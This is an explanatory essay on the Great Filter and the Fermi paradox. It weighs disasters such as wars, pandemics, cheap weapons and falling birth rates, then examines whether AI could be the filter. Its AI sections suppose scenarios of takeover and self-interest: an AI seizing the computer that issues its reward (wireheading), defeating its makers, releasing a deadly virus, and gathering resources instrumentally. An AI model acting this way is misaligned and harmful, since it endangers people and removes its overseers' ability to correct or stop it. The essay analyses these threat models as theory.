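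Catastrophic supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (narrow jets of radiation from certain exploding or merging stars) are rarer still. Wilman and colleagues estimate that Earth now faces about one per billion years, or a 0.1 per cent chance in a million years. Gamma-ray bursts were more frequent when the Galaxy was younger, and some astronomers think they repeatedly set back life across large regions. That might help explain why no civilisation appeared very early, but it would not stop one at our stage today.

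### War, disease and climate

In *Don't fear the Filter*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2014) makes a similar objection to the idea that man-made disasters are the filter. He says global warming might kill 100 million civilisations in every billion, or even 900 million, but could not kill 999,999,999, because occasionally one would reach space before it ruined its planet (quoted on the EA Forum's *Great Filter* page). He thinks nuclear war is an unlikely filter for the same reason.

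Whether a civilisation has a nuclear war depends on its politics. A species that united under one government before it discovered nuclear weapons would have nobody to fight except rebels. To stop a civilisation, a nuclear war would also have to kill everyone or make recovery permanently impossible. Bostrom's list of possible existential disasters includes a nuclear war, but one fought with much larger stockpiles than exist today.

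An engineered pandemic could spread without a war and might come from a small laboratory. But the harm it did would depend on how closely a civilisation's members lived together, how varied their genes were and how easily they could isolate themselves, all of which would differ between civilisations. A few thousand survivors in a sealed shelter could be enough to start again. Pandemics could be the filter only if nearly every civilisation had no such shelter, or if whoever released the germ could break into all of them.

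Greenhouse warming depends on a planet's fuels and atmosphere, but any civilisation that uses energy produces waste heat. Wilman and colleagues report that if human energy use kept growing by 2.6 per cent a year, this heat would begin to warm Earth directly by about 2250. Switching to cleaner sources would not prevent this, so every species faces a limit on its energy use. A civilisation can stay within the limit by ending the growth, and Wilman and colleagues calculate that a stable population could live well on a constant energy supply. A civilisation could also build probes long before it reached the limit, or move its industry into space.

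### Accidents and cheap weapons

Bostrom thinks the most likely filter is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Such a danger would not require every species to make the same political mistakes.

A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the planet could stop nearly every civilisation if practically all of them ran it before sending out probes and known physics gave them no reason to expect the danger. Particle collisions seem unlikely to be such an experiment, because cosmic rays already strike planets with more energy than any accelerator has reached. An unknown experiment with no natural equivalent is harder to rule out.

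The disaster would also have to stay local. The EA Forum page quotes Grace's point that a disaster that would "destroy space itself" cannot be the filter. If an experiment set off destruction that spread at the speed of light, the destruction would reach each place at the same time as the light from its start. Since we are still here, no civilisation in our past light cone can have set off such a disaster, so it cannot explain why none of them expanded.

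Hanson mentions a happier possibility. Advanced civilisations might learn to create small new universes with unlimited resources, through a process that also causes an explosion as powerful as a supernova. The explosion would have to stop nearly every would-be colonist from escaping. Nothing in known physics implies that this would happen, but it would remove civilisations from view without being a tragedy for all their members.

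Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes how it governs itself. He imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a discovery that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. One of his hypothetical examples is "easy nukes", which anyone could build cheaply at home without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons actually need.

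Under those conditions, very few people would have to want destruction for it to happen. The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's view that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". If each of eight billion people had a one in 100 million chance per year of using the weapon, there would be 80 attacks a year on average, and the chance of a year without one would be e^−80. Variety between individuals therefore makes this danger more reliable, even though variety between civilisations makes a filter less so.

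This is the best of the non-AI candidates, but a filter requires much more than the hypothesis does. Bostrom counts as devastation either the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. For a cheap weapon to be the filter, it would have to kill everyone, or enough people to prevent any recovery. Nearly every civilisation would also have to discover it before finding a defence or leaving its planet. Some species might have too few destructive individuals, and others might watch everyone so closely that nobody could build the weapon.

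### Governments that forbid expansion

Control strict enough to keep anyone from making a cheap weapon could itself stop a civilisation from expanding. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson distinguishes disasters of too little coordination, such as wars that a world government could have prevented, from disasters of too much. A government confined to one star might fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually become more powerful than it. It could ban interstellar travel, or research that might make it possible. Bostrom also lists a permanent totalitarian regime, protected by surveillance and mind control, as a possible danger.

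Nobody would have to die in this scenario, and we would see little sign of it. But the ban would have to last a very long time. For a government to have at most a one in a million chance of collapsing within a million years, its chance of collapse must stay below about one in ten billion per century. No human institution is nearly that stable, though new technology might make a regime much more stable than any in history. Hanson considers the scenario unlikely, but not more obviously unlikely than the death of all life on Earth, so he could not say whether more or less world government would reduce the risk.

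A cheap weapon and a permanent ban on expansion would together stop more civilisations than either would alone. The weapon would destroy civilisations with weak governments, and the ban would stop many of those with governments strong enough to control the weapon. But some governments might control such weapons and still allow, or even order, expansion.

### Falling birth rates

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations stop having enough children to replace themselves. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size. Dougan expects the average to settle near 1.35. In his model, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, then falls to ten million by 2549 and 10,000 by about 3000. If the average fell to 0.6, the population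 would reach 10,000 in 2434.

Dougan gives four reasons to expect the same elsewhere. An intelligent species would be at the top of its food chain, so it would not need many offspring to replace those that predators eat. It would also save most of its young with medicine, invent contraception, and become prosperous enough to prefer other ways of spending its time. Dougan admits that the argument relies heavily on human experience, but says that theories about nuclear war do too.

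The decline is real, but projecting the average birth rate forward does not show that it will end in extinction. A community of 100,000 people who have three children per woman, and whose children all stay and do the same, would number about 60 million by 2549, assuming 29 years to a generation. That is six times Dougan's forecast for the whole world. Hanson's point that those who multiply end up dominating applies here too, and he notes that only global control over reproduction could prevent it. The surrounding culture might keep drawing the community's children away, and Dougan is right that governments have had little success in raising birth rates. But for depopulation to be the filter, every such minority would have to fail to keep growing, in practically every civilisation.

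Dougan suggests that a shrinking, ageing population might lose the workers and inventors it needs for space travel. This would have to happen before anyone launched a self-replicating probe, and in the main forecast humanity still has about a billion people in the 2200s. Dougan also argues that machines will not take over the task because they will never become conscious and will stop when their owners die out. But a probe would not need to be conscious to follow instructions to copy itself.

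### Killers from elsewhere

An older civilisation that destroyed all newcomers could stop civilisations far more reliably than any danger that arises separately on each planet. It would have to decide only once to send out killer probes, as with the quiet probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

But the killers would have to be hidden everywhere a civilisation might arise. Hanson doubts that such probes would leave the systems they visited unused, since colonies would give them more probes and deny resources to rivals. Alexander also finds exterminators implausible, because he thinks superintelligent civilisations should be able to detect and neutralise threats. It is also hard to see why the killers would have spared us, given that Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for over two billion years and people have been sending radio signals into space for about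 a century. They might wait until a civilisation launches its first probe, but waiting would give the civilisation time to become more dangerous.

The older civilisation would also have had to pass every step itself and spread across a vast region without our noticing. It could still end our own future, but it could not explain why nobody had ever expanded, because we would have been wrong to infer that from the silence.

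### Several dangers at once

Alexander's objection applies to each danger taken alone, but a civilisation has to survive all of them. Wilman and colleagues note that a combination of threats could have the same effect as a single great one. If the dangers are independent, the chances of surviving each multiply:

| Share of civilisations that each danger stops | Number of dangers needed to reduce a million civilisations to about one |
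|---|---|
| 99% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 1 in 6 | 76 |

The same calculation applies to a single long-lasting risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If every civilisation faced that risk in every century, about 160,000 in a million would survive for 1,000 years, but only one in a million would survive for 7,600. Whether a risk of this size could act as a filter therefore depends on how long civilisations take to spread beyond its reach.

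The multiplication works only if survivors of one danger are no better than others at surviving the next. They probably would be, because caution, cooperation and good shelters help against many dangers. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand reduced its risk to 1 per cent per century. About 470 of the million would still exist after 7,600 years. Several dangers can account for more of the filter than Alexander's objection suggests, but a small group of unusually safe civilisations could still survive them all.

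### Dangers that are not filters

A danger that fails these tests can still be likely to kill us. In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), Gregory Lewis imagines that a planet has a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion. Almost the whole filter would be in the past, but a species in our position would still probably die.

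It is a mistake to treat every probability of disaster as the share of civilisations that the disaster destroys. A 10 per cent risk from engineered pandemics could mean that they kill one civilisation in ten. It could also mean that we are 90 per cent sure they are manageable, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that they kill practically every civilisation that develops biotechnology. The risk to us is the same in both cases, but pandemics could be the filter only in the second.

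In *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, Armstrong argues that a late filter should make us worry more about risks whose probabilities are very uncertain, such as those from biotechnology. It should hardly change our estimate of the risk from asteroids, because we know fairly well how often they strike.

Some disasters that matter enormously to us would have no effect on the filter. *Disambiguating Doom* points out that humanity could lose billions of people and still recover and reach the stars. Even if everyone died, another species might evolve on Earth and expand in our place.

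## What is the case that AI stops civilisations?

A civilisation could avoid nuclear war and engineered plagues and still reach the stars, but it would struggle to get there without AI. A probe that mines an asteroid and copies itself light years from home has to work without instructions, so a civilisation that sends one must already know how to build very capable machines. Nearly every civilisation would therefore face any danger from such machines shortly before it could expand. Refusing to build them would avoid the danger but also rule out the easiest way to spread. To be the future filter, AI would have to end or confine almost every civilisation that builds it, without leaving machines that spread in that civilisation's place.

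### A race between AI and spaceflight

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett made the best-known version of this claim in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024). He compares how fast AI and space settlement develop. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, while settling space requires a great deal of energy, new materials, and ways to stay healthy in a hostile environment. Machines might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or centuries. If the same is true elsewhere, every civilisation goes through a period when it has dangerous AI and only one planet to live on.

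Garrett describes two ways this period could end badly. Rival groups might hand their weapons and defence decisions to AI systems, which could turn a limited clash into a nuclear war before anyone had time to intervene. Garrett adds in an article for The Conversation that such a war could destroy the AI systems too. A civilisation that avoided this might build artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers. The superintelligence would not need its makers, and might see their demand for energy and space as a nuisance and release a deadly virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines through brain implants, because a superintelligence would gain little from partners that think slowly and wear out.

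Garrett concludes that governments should regulate AI internationally, including its military uses, and that humanity should settle other planets as soon as it can. If a disaster struck one planet, survivors on others could learn from it, and people could test advanced AI at distant, isolated outposts. But he expects effective regulation to be "very difficult, if not impossible", because researchers all over the world work on AI, the technology changes faster than the rules, and some governments will be tempted to cheat.

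A second planet would be a good defence against a war at home but a poor one against a hostile superintelligence. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a blog post about Garrett's paper, points out that machines can withstand much greater acceleration than people, so they could reach a colony before the settlers.

### What Garrett calculates and what he assumes

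The paper contains one calculation, which uses the Drake equation. Garrett puts the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 per year. He gives the next three, for life, intelligence and technology, a combined value of 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any time is then

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

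If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, there are one or two in the Galaxy.

The lifetime *L* is an assumption. Garrett's article in The Conversation gives an even shorter lifetime of less than 100 years. He bases it on the time between about 1960, when people became able to exchange signals between the stars, and about 2040, when he expects superintelligence. He therefore assumes that other civilisations exist, that they all build superintelligence about as soon after radio as he expects us to, and that it destroys nearly all of them before they settle another planet. Another reader of the Centauri Dreams post complained that Garrett assumes his conclusion, which is a fair criticism of the lifetime estimate.

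Garrett says that one or two civilisations would be consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any. But far longer lifetimes would be consistent with it too. One of the surveys he cites covered 1,327 nearby stars. If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars and civilisations are spread evenly among them, these are the chances that the survey included even one:

| Average lifetime | Civilisations in the Galaxy | Chance that the survey included one |
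|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 1 in 38 million |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 100 million years | 1 million | 1 in 75 |

The Great Filter concerns how many civilisations have ever had the chance to expand. On Garrett's figures, one appears every 100 years, or 100 million over the Galaxy's roughly ten billion years. AI could explain why none of them filled the Galaxy only if it stopped all but about one in 100 million. An average lifetime of 200 years assumes almost no exceptions, because if just one civilisation in a million lasted a billion years, the average would be over 1,000 years. If biologists are right that life and intelligence are many orders of magnitude rarer than Garrett assumes, there may have been no other civilisations for AI to stop.

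Garrett has since offered a different explanation that fits the radio silence equally well. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces *L* with τ, the time for which our instruments could detect a civilisation. Its technology grows exponentially at a rate α, and we can detect it only between a lower level *K*_min and an upper level *K*_max, beyond which it uses methods that our searches would miss. The window is then

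$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett takes the upper level to be a million times the lower one, or about 20 doublings. The window lasts 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if it doubles every year, as it might under a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He calls this a "transcendence filter". AI makes civilisations hard to detect but doesn't kill them, and they may last for a very long time. A 100-year window and death after 100 years both predict a single detectable civilisation, so we can't use radio silence to decide between them. But if the civilisations survive, we still need to explain why none of them has expanded.

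### Bailey's argument by elimination

Mark Bailey (2023), of the National Intelligence University in the United States, wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?* for intelligence officers. He arrives at AI by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks a filter has to strike too quickly for an intelligent species to respond, and that climate change is too slow. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, and the governments that have them are reluctant to use them because they fear retaliation. AI is spreading everywhere, and even its developers can't fully explain how it behaves. Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on Earth, notes that the Neanderthals died out after they met our species, and calls for a worldwide moratorium on some kinds of AI research.

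Bailey rules out a rare origin of life too easily. He argues that life can't be rare because Earth should be typical of planets like it, but he overlooks Carter's point that observers would find life in their past however rare it was.

Bailey is more helpful on what an AI might do. He uses two of Bostrom's ideas to answer people who expect machines to have no urge to expand because they did not evolve to compete. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of any intelligence can have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means, such as surviving, gaining resources and improving their technology. An AI could therefore come into conflict with its makers without hating them. But an AI that wants resources also has a reason to look for them in space, and Bailey suggests that the AI descendants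 of other species may be travelling through the universe and killing biological rivals. AI can be the filter only if something usually prevents AIs from spreading in this way.

### War before machines can manage alone

A war that came early enough would leave neither people nor machines to expand into space. Power stations, mines and chip factories still need people, so a war that killed nearly everyone would soon stop the computers as well. Once machines can run and repair an industry by themselves, they could keep going after such a war. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates, very roughly, that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having such an industry in space. Companies are already working on parts of it. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory and said they aimed to send about 80 per cent of its computing capacity into orbit, though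 nobody has shown that this will work.

Suppose that, until a civilisation has self-sufficient machines, it faces the same chance every year of a war from which it never recovers. For only one in 100 million civilisations to survive this period, that chance would have to be about 31 per cent a year if the period lasts 50 years, or 9 per cent a year if it lasts 200.

Defenders of this mechanism can argue that competition gives each side a reason to hand more control to its machines, because a side that waits for human approval reacts more slowly than one that doesn't. Garrett notes that governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because of the advantage it offers. This competitive pressure would exist on any planet with armed rivals, whatever its inhabitants were like.

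But some species might have a single government before they develop AI. Others might agree to keep certain weapons under manual control, as the nuclear powers could do now. To end a civilisation, the war would also have to destroy both sides. If AI gives one side a quick victory, the winner keeps its factories and its AI and may face no further rivals. War could plausibly stop many civilisations, but it's hard to see why it would stop all but one in 100 million.

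### An AI that does not outlast its makers

An AI might kill its makers without being able to replace them. For example, a system that is very good at biology might design a virus that kills everyone, either by mistake or because someone asks it to. The power would then fail, and the computers would stop within days or weeks. This scenario requires the AI to still depend on people when it kills them. Garrett makes the related point that ordinary AI may need the support of a biological civilisation, while a superintelligence would not.

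If an AI planned ahead and its goals required it to keep running, it would gain nothing by killing the people who maintained it while it still needed them. An early disaster is therefore more likely to come from an accident, a human order, or an AI with a goal that doesn't depend on its own survival.

A defender could answer that AI may become able to destroy a civilisation before it can replace the workforce. Designing a virus takes knowledge and a small laboratory, but replacing a whole workforce takes vast numbers of robots, which have to be built first. If destruction is generally easier than running an economy, every civilisation will pass through a stage when its AI can destroy it but can't yet run its economy. This doesn't require armed rivals, so it could happen on more planets than war.

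However, this makes AI another way to cause the kinds of disaster that civilisations could already cause without it, and some civilisations would escape for the same reasons. An AI that was running out of power could not hunt people in sealed shelters for long. Some survivors' descendants might rebuild and be more careful.

Alternatively, an AI might be able to survive alone but have no reason to continue. If its only goal was to win a war, it might kill everyone who could resist and then stop. The orthogonality thesis allows for goals like this. But people usually build AI systems to keep doing useful work, and a civilisation advanced enough to build one such AI would probably have thousands of other AI systems. Those would all have to stop as well, or depend on the one that did. If an AI with more lasting goals survived in even one civilisation in 10,000, that would be 10,000 civilisations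 out of 100 million.

### An AI that gets what it wants at home

Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. A system that came to pursue the number itself might take control of the computer that issues the reward and set the reward to its maximum. Researchers call this wireheading. After that, the AI might have no reason to expand to other stars.

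An AI that only adjusted its own reward would not stop a civilisation by itself, because it would be useless to its makers, who would turn it off and try a different design. To be the filter, it would have to defeat its makers before losing interest in everything except its reward.

A defender could reply that the same motive might lead an AI to take over its home world and then stay there. Its makers threaten its reward because they can switch it off, but a planet ten light years away poses no such threat. The AI might therefore secure its computers and power supply and do nothing more. The temptation to secure its reward would also come from how it was trained, and any species might discover the same training method.

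Whether the AI stays at home depends on what it values. If it cares about its total reward over all future time, it has a reason to prepare for asteroid impacts, the death of its star, and rivals that might arrive from elsewhere, and colonies would help with all of these. But an AI that cares only about its reward in the next few minutes has little reason to plan a takeover that could take years. The mechanism therefore works only if the AI looks far enough ahead to defeat its makers, but not far enough to worry about what could later happen to it.

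The same difficulty arises with other limited goals. An AI whose task is to keep one factory running might still seek more resources to make failure less likely, because it could never be certain of success. Designers could build an AI that stops once its result is good enough. Such an AI would be less likely to spread through space, but also less likely to overthrow the people who built it.

### Handing over the decisions

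AI might also stop a civilisation from expanding even if it kills no one. In 1988 Rudolf Albrecht argued that technological knowledge can grow beyond what any individual can understand or control, and that people might become passengers in a conquest of space run by their computers. He also thought the technologies needed for this conquest could change the reasons for wanting it.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* summarises a May 2026 article by Sergey Popov in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. Popov argues that as a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, they leave more of its large decisions to AI. In his view, people want to spread through the Galaxy largely for irrational reasons, such as prestige and romance. A rational AI would not share these reasons, so it would see little point in spreading.

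Hart objected that older theories, in which civilisations choose to stay at home, required every species to have the same preferences at every stage of its history. This proposal has an advantage because the species' original differences may matter much less if they all eventually hand their decisions to similar machines. AI could also make a policy against expansion far more stable than any human institution has been. A human government changes when its members die or lose power, but an AI could check stored copies of its instructions for errors and follow them for millions of years.

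The main objection is that being rational doesn't determine an agent's goals. A rational AI might reject an expensive human colony built for glory and still send out machines to preserve knowledge, study other planets or keep a backup of its civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts Popov's point about prestige but argues that such goals would make at least some expansion rational. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that many other goals would too. Popov could be right that AI will remove some human motives for expansion, but AI could be the filter only if it also lacked nearly every other motive.

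A defender of Popov's argument might say that the AI would inherit its goals from people who had lost interest in the stars and mainly wanted comfort and safety. That seems possible for one civilisation. But some of its members might still want to expand before the handover, and if they controlled the first powerful AI, they could make that goal permanent. The stability that helps the argument could therefore also make expansion harder to stop.

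In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed a related idea, the transcension hypothesis, which says that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computers, and lose interest in spreading out. This might describe where they use most of their resources, but it doesn't explain why they would never use a tiny share for anything else. A civilisation that keeps all its computers in one place also risks losing everything in a single disaster.

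### Could the mechanisms work together?

Several hurdles could together stop almost every civilisation. A civilisation might first have to avoid a final war and then avoid a disaster caused by AI that still depends on people. After that, whoever was in charge, whether an AI or a society that relied on one, would have to want to expand. If each of these three hurdles independently stopped 99 per cent of the civilisations that reached it, 100 out of 100 million would get through. For only one to get through, each hurdle would have to stop about 99.8 per cent.

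This is a better case for AI as the filter than any single mechanism makes, but it still requires three very high failure rates that nobody has derived from evidence. The hurdles are also unlikely to be independent. Members of a civilisation that cooperates well enough to prevent a war might have less reason to fear what colonists would do, and so be more willing to let them leave.

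## Why would a runaway AI fail to explain the silence?

Most people who fear a runaway AI expect it to keep taking whatever matter and energy it can reach, rather than die with its makers or stay where it was built. Such an AI would be a disaster for the civilisation that built it, but it would also be an expanding civilisation itself. The Great Silence is therefore as much evidence against AIs that destroy their makers and spread as it is against peaceful settlers.

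### How the objection arose

Bostrom included advanced AI in his 2008 list of candidates for the filter. Grace seems to have been the first to publish the objection, in two posts from November 2010. One of them, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, identifies existential risks that can't account for any of the filter. Some of these would destroy humanity without preventing the settlement of space. Superintelligent AI is one, because it would presumably be better at settling space than we are.

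In *Beware future filters*, Hanson ruled out a powerful unfriendly AI as a future filter because "we'd see the paperclips out there", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into them. For the same reason, he ruled out fast-spreading grey goo (tiny machines that copy themselves out of control) and the risk that our descendants will have values unlike ours. That left slower grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. He thought all of these were unlikely, so he concluded that either the whole filter is in our past or some danger, on this list or not, is far worse than it looks.

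In a later post, Hanson added in brackets that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly AI, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis built a full argument on this remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He first posted the argument in 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where it started a long debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, commented that its researchers had always thought unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle.

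A runaway AI that spreads would make the silence harder to explain. Suppose that a million civilisations have reached our stage and that one in 1,000 would choose to expand. We then have to explain why we see none of those 1,000 expansions. If a tenth of the million also lose control to an AI that spreads, we have to explain why we see none of about 100,000. The other steps must then be about 100 times as hard to pass as we would have thought without AI.

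One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* doubted that anyone had seriously claimed that AI was the filter. The claim would replace the idea that all biological civilisations choose to stay at home with the equally odd idea that all robotic ones do. Other commenters could cite only lists of possible answers to the Fermi paradox. Bailey and Garrett have since made the claim seriously.

### The product of two numbers

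Let *n* be the expected number of civilisations, apart from ours, that reached our stage early enough and near enough for us to have noticed if they had produced an expansion. We would notice if we could see it, or if it had already reached Earth, in which case we would probably not be here. Let *q* be the fraction of these civilisations that produced an expanding AI. The expected number of such AIs is *nq*, and if the civilisations are independent, the chance of silence is at most

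$$e^{-nq}$$

If *n* is a million and *q* is 0.1, we should expect 100,000 expansions, and silence would be practically impossible. If *n* is 0.01, we should expect only 0.005 expansions even if *q* is 0.5, and the chance of silence is 99.5 per cent.

The silence has at least about a 5 per cent chance only if *nq* is no more than three, which gives these limits:

| Civilisations that could have produced an expansion we would notice (*n*) | Highest share that can have produced an expanding AI (*q*) |
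|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3 or fewer | no limit |

The silence limits the product, so we can learn about *q* from it only if we know something about *n*, which is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten. In the bottom row, the sky could still look empty even if every civilisation that reached our stage lost everything to an expanding AI.

The silence also can't tell us which kind of expansion is rarer. If a further fraction *s* of civilisations expand without losing control of their AI, the chance of silence becomes

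$$e^{-n(q+s)}$$

Only the sum of *q* and *s* appears in this formula. Someone might think that a misaligned AI is three times as likely to expand from Earth as people or machines that share our values. After seeing an empty sky, they may decide that both kinds of expansion are less likely, but they have no reason to change the ratio unless they thought it depended on how common expansions are.

### A late filter or an expanding AI

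Lewis's main conclusion is that two popular beliefs conflict: that the filter lies ahead of us, and that an expanding AI is the greatest danger we face. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage, so *n* is large and *q* must be tiny. If *q* is as high as 10 per cent, *n* can't be much above 30. With 10^22 stars, the steps before our stage would then have to account for more than 20 of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

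Grace reaches the same conclusion in the other post by considering our own future. An AI that took over everything within reach of Earth would complete the last step from dead matter to an expanding civilisation. Since nobody in our past light cone seems to have done this, we would be the first, and the whole filter would lie behind us. Any evidence that part of the filter lies ahead is therefore evidence that no such AI will come from Earth.

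Even a small future filter has a large effect. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson counts 10^20 stars, so the whole filter lowers the odds by 20 powers of ten. If just two of those powers, a tenth of the total, lie ahead, the chance that anything from Earth, including AI, will start a visible expansion is below 1 per cent.

Grace adds that SIA favours a late filter, which makes an expanding AI much less likely still. Under SSA, the answer depends on whether AIs belong in the reference class. If they do, an expanding AI would probably contain or create so many observers that we should be surprised not to be among them, so we should doubt that one is coming. If they don't, the doomsday argument makes an early end for humanity more likely, and an AI could cause it.

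A late filter would still be cause for concern. One commenter on Lewis's post says it would mean either that superintelligent AI is very hard to build or that most civilisations die before they build it. Another points out that some unidentified danger would then have to be much more likely to stop us than an intelligence explosion. That danger would have to come before superintelligence in practically every civilisation, even though civilisations may discover technologies in different orders.

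An early filter is not a reason to worry less about AI, because a danger can be likely to kill us without being the filter. Another commenter thought Lewis should have made the weaker claim that AI can't be the *only* great filter.

### Would it want the stars?

Everything so far assumes that a runaway AI would expand. The main reason to think so is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which applies here because matter and energy help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to expand into space, even if expansion is not itself a goal, because more metal lets it make more paperclips.

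People who warn about AI use the same reasoning to explain why it might kill us. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) repeats a well-known line, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". But human bodies are a negligible share of the matter in the Solar System, which is itself a negligible share of the Galaxy's. An AI that wanted our atoms would have even more reason to want the rest, so anyone who thinks AI is the filter needs a different explanation of why it would kill us.

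Cost is unlikely to hold such an AI back. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev considers a probe of 10 kilograms that travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or about nine hours of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collector at Earth's distance from the Sun. Such a probe could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Ivliev says that sending backups to other stars is rational if

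$$pV > c$$

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value that the civilisation gives to its own survival, and *c* is the cost of the probes. The cost is so small that almost any concern for the distant future is enough.

The formula is too simple in two ways. The benefit depends on how much the probes reduce the risk, not on the whole of *p*. The cost should also include the danger that a distant copy will change its goals and become a rival, which an AI might fear more than an asteroid. The AI could reduce this danger by sending probes that can't copy themselves or that have little intelligence, though these would be less useful as backups.

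*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a 2011 LessWrong post, argues that most AIs would not expand. It accepts that an AI will not care about humans unless somebody makes it care, but says the same is true of conquering the universe. It also argues that an AI with a simple goal would probably do no more than the goal required, and that engineers skilled enough to build an AI that could take over the universe would be unlikely to forget to limit the time, space and energy it could use.

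Comparing caring about humans to caring about conquest is misleading, because an AI can take resources as a means without caring about them as an end. The point about engineers is better. One commenter on the post notes that AIs that would take over the universe may be common among all possible minds but less common among those that people would choose to program. Another replies that people build trading programs and search engines to work as fast as possible, and will want the same from more capable machines.

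Whoever is right about typical engineers, a few careless civilisations among many would be enough to end the silence.

### Fronts too fast to see

An AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would reach us soon after the light that reveals it. A commenter on Lewis's post therefore argued that the silence isn't evidence against expanding AIs. They guessed that a civilisation takes less than 200 years to go from being detectable to building a superintelligence, so we would be unlikely to see one during that time. If so, every civilisation could end in an expanding AI and young civilisations would still see an empty sky.

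Carl Shulman answered that fast expansion also uses up the places where new civilisations could arise. If such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the universe long ago, and the great majority of civilisations that see an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. For example, if an average of ten expansions should have reached any given place by now, only one place in 22,000 is still free. Earlier, when the average was one, 37 per cent of places were free. Shulman added that an AI that had colonised Earth would have kept us from observing an empty sky just as surely as a visible front of expansion would.

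The commenter replied that we already know when we live and that no AI has taken Earth, and that, given those facts, we should expect an empty sky. This is another form of the dispute over how to count observers. Shulman's answer works whether we count the observers who see what we see or measure their share of all observers, but not if we compare ourselves only with other observers on unoccupied planets at our date. The commenter admitted worrying that we seem to have arrived so late.

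Even if we take Earth's survival for granted, speed is not enough to hide a large number of expansions. We then count only civilisations whose expansions we could see but which could not have reached us yet. If they expand at 99 per cent of light speed, these are about 3 per cent of the total, so an *n* of a million falls to 30,000. At 99.9 per cent, it falls to 3,000, and *q* still can't be much above one in 1,000.

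### AIs that stay at home or hide

Some AIs might achieve their goals at home and have no reason to leave. A commenter on Lewis's post imagines an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might put everyone into permanent bliss, work out how to blow up the Sun, and shut itself down. Another replies that an AI seeking the highest possible chance of success could use few resources to send out probes and prevent anything from going wrong, such as aliens restoring the Sun.

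According to a further comment, designers would have to give an AI a goal that penalised gathering resources, and anyone who did this was probably trying to build a safe AI. This makes an AI that kills its makers but stays at home harder to explain, though not impossible, since the designers could get the limit right and something else wrong. But if *n* is a million, practically every civilisation's AI would have to stay at home. The commenter who had suggested that AIs might do so accepted that this was probably too much to expect.

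AIs might also hide rather than expand, for fear of being attacked, if none of them knows whether an older and stronger one is watching. One commenter describes this as a game in which 100 people sit in separate rooms and each choose to expand or hide. One of them is the strongest, but nobody knows who. If the strongest player expands, they win a large prize *L* and everyone else gets nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hides gets a small prize *S* and everyone who expands gets nothing.

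If all the others hide, a player who hides is certain to get *S*, while a player who expands has a one in 100 chance of getting *L*. On average, expanding pays more if

$$L > 100\,S$$

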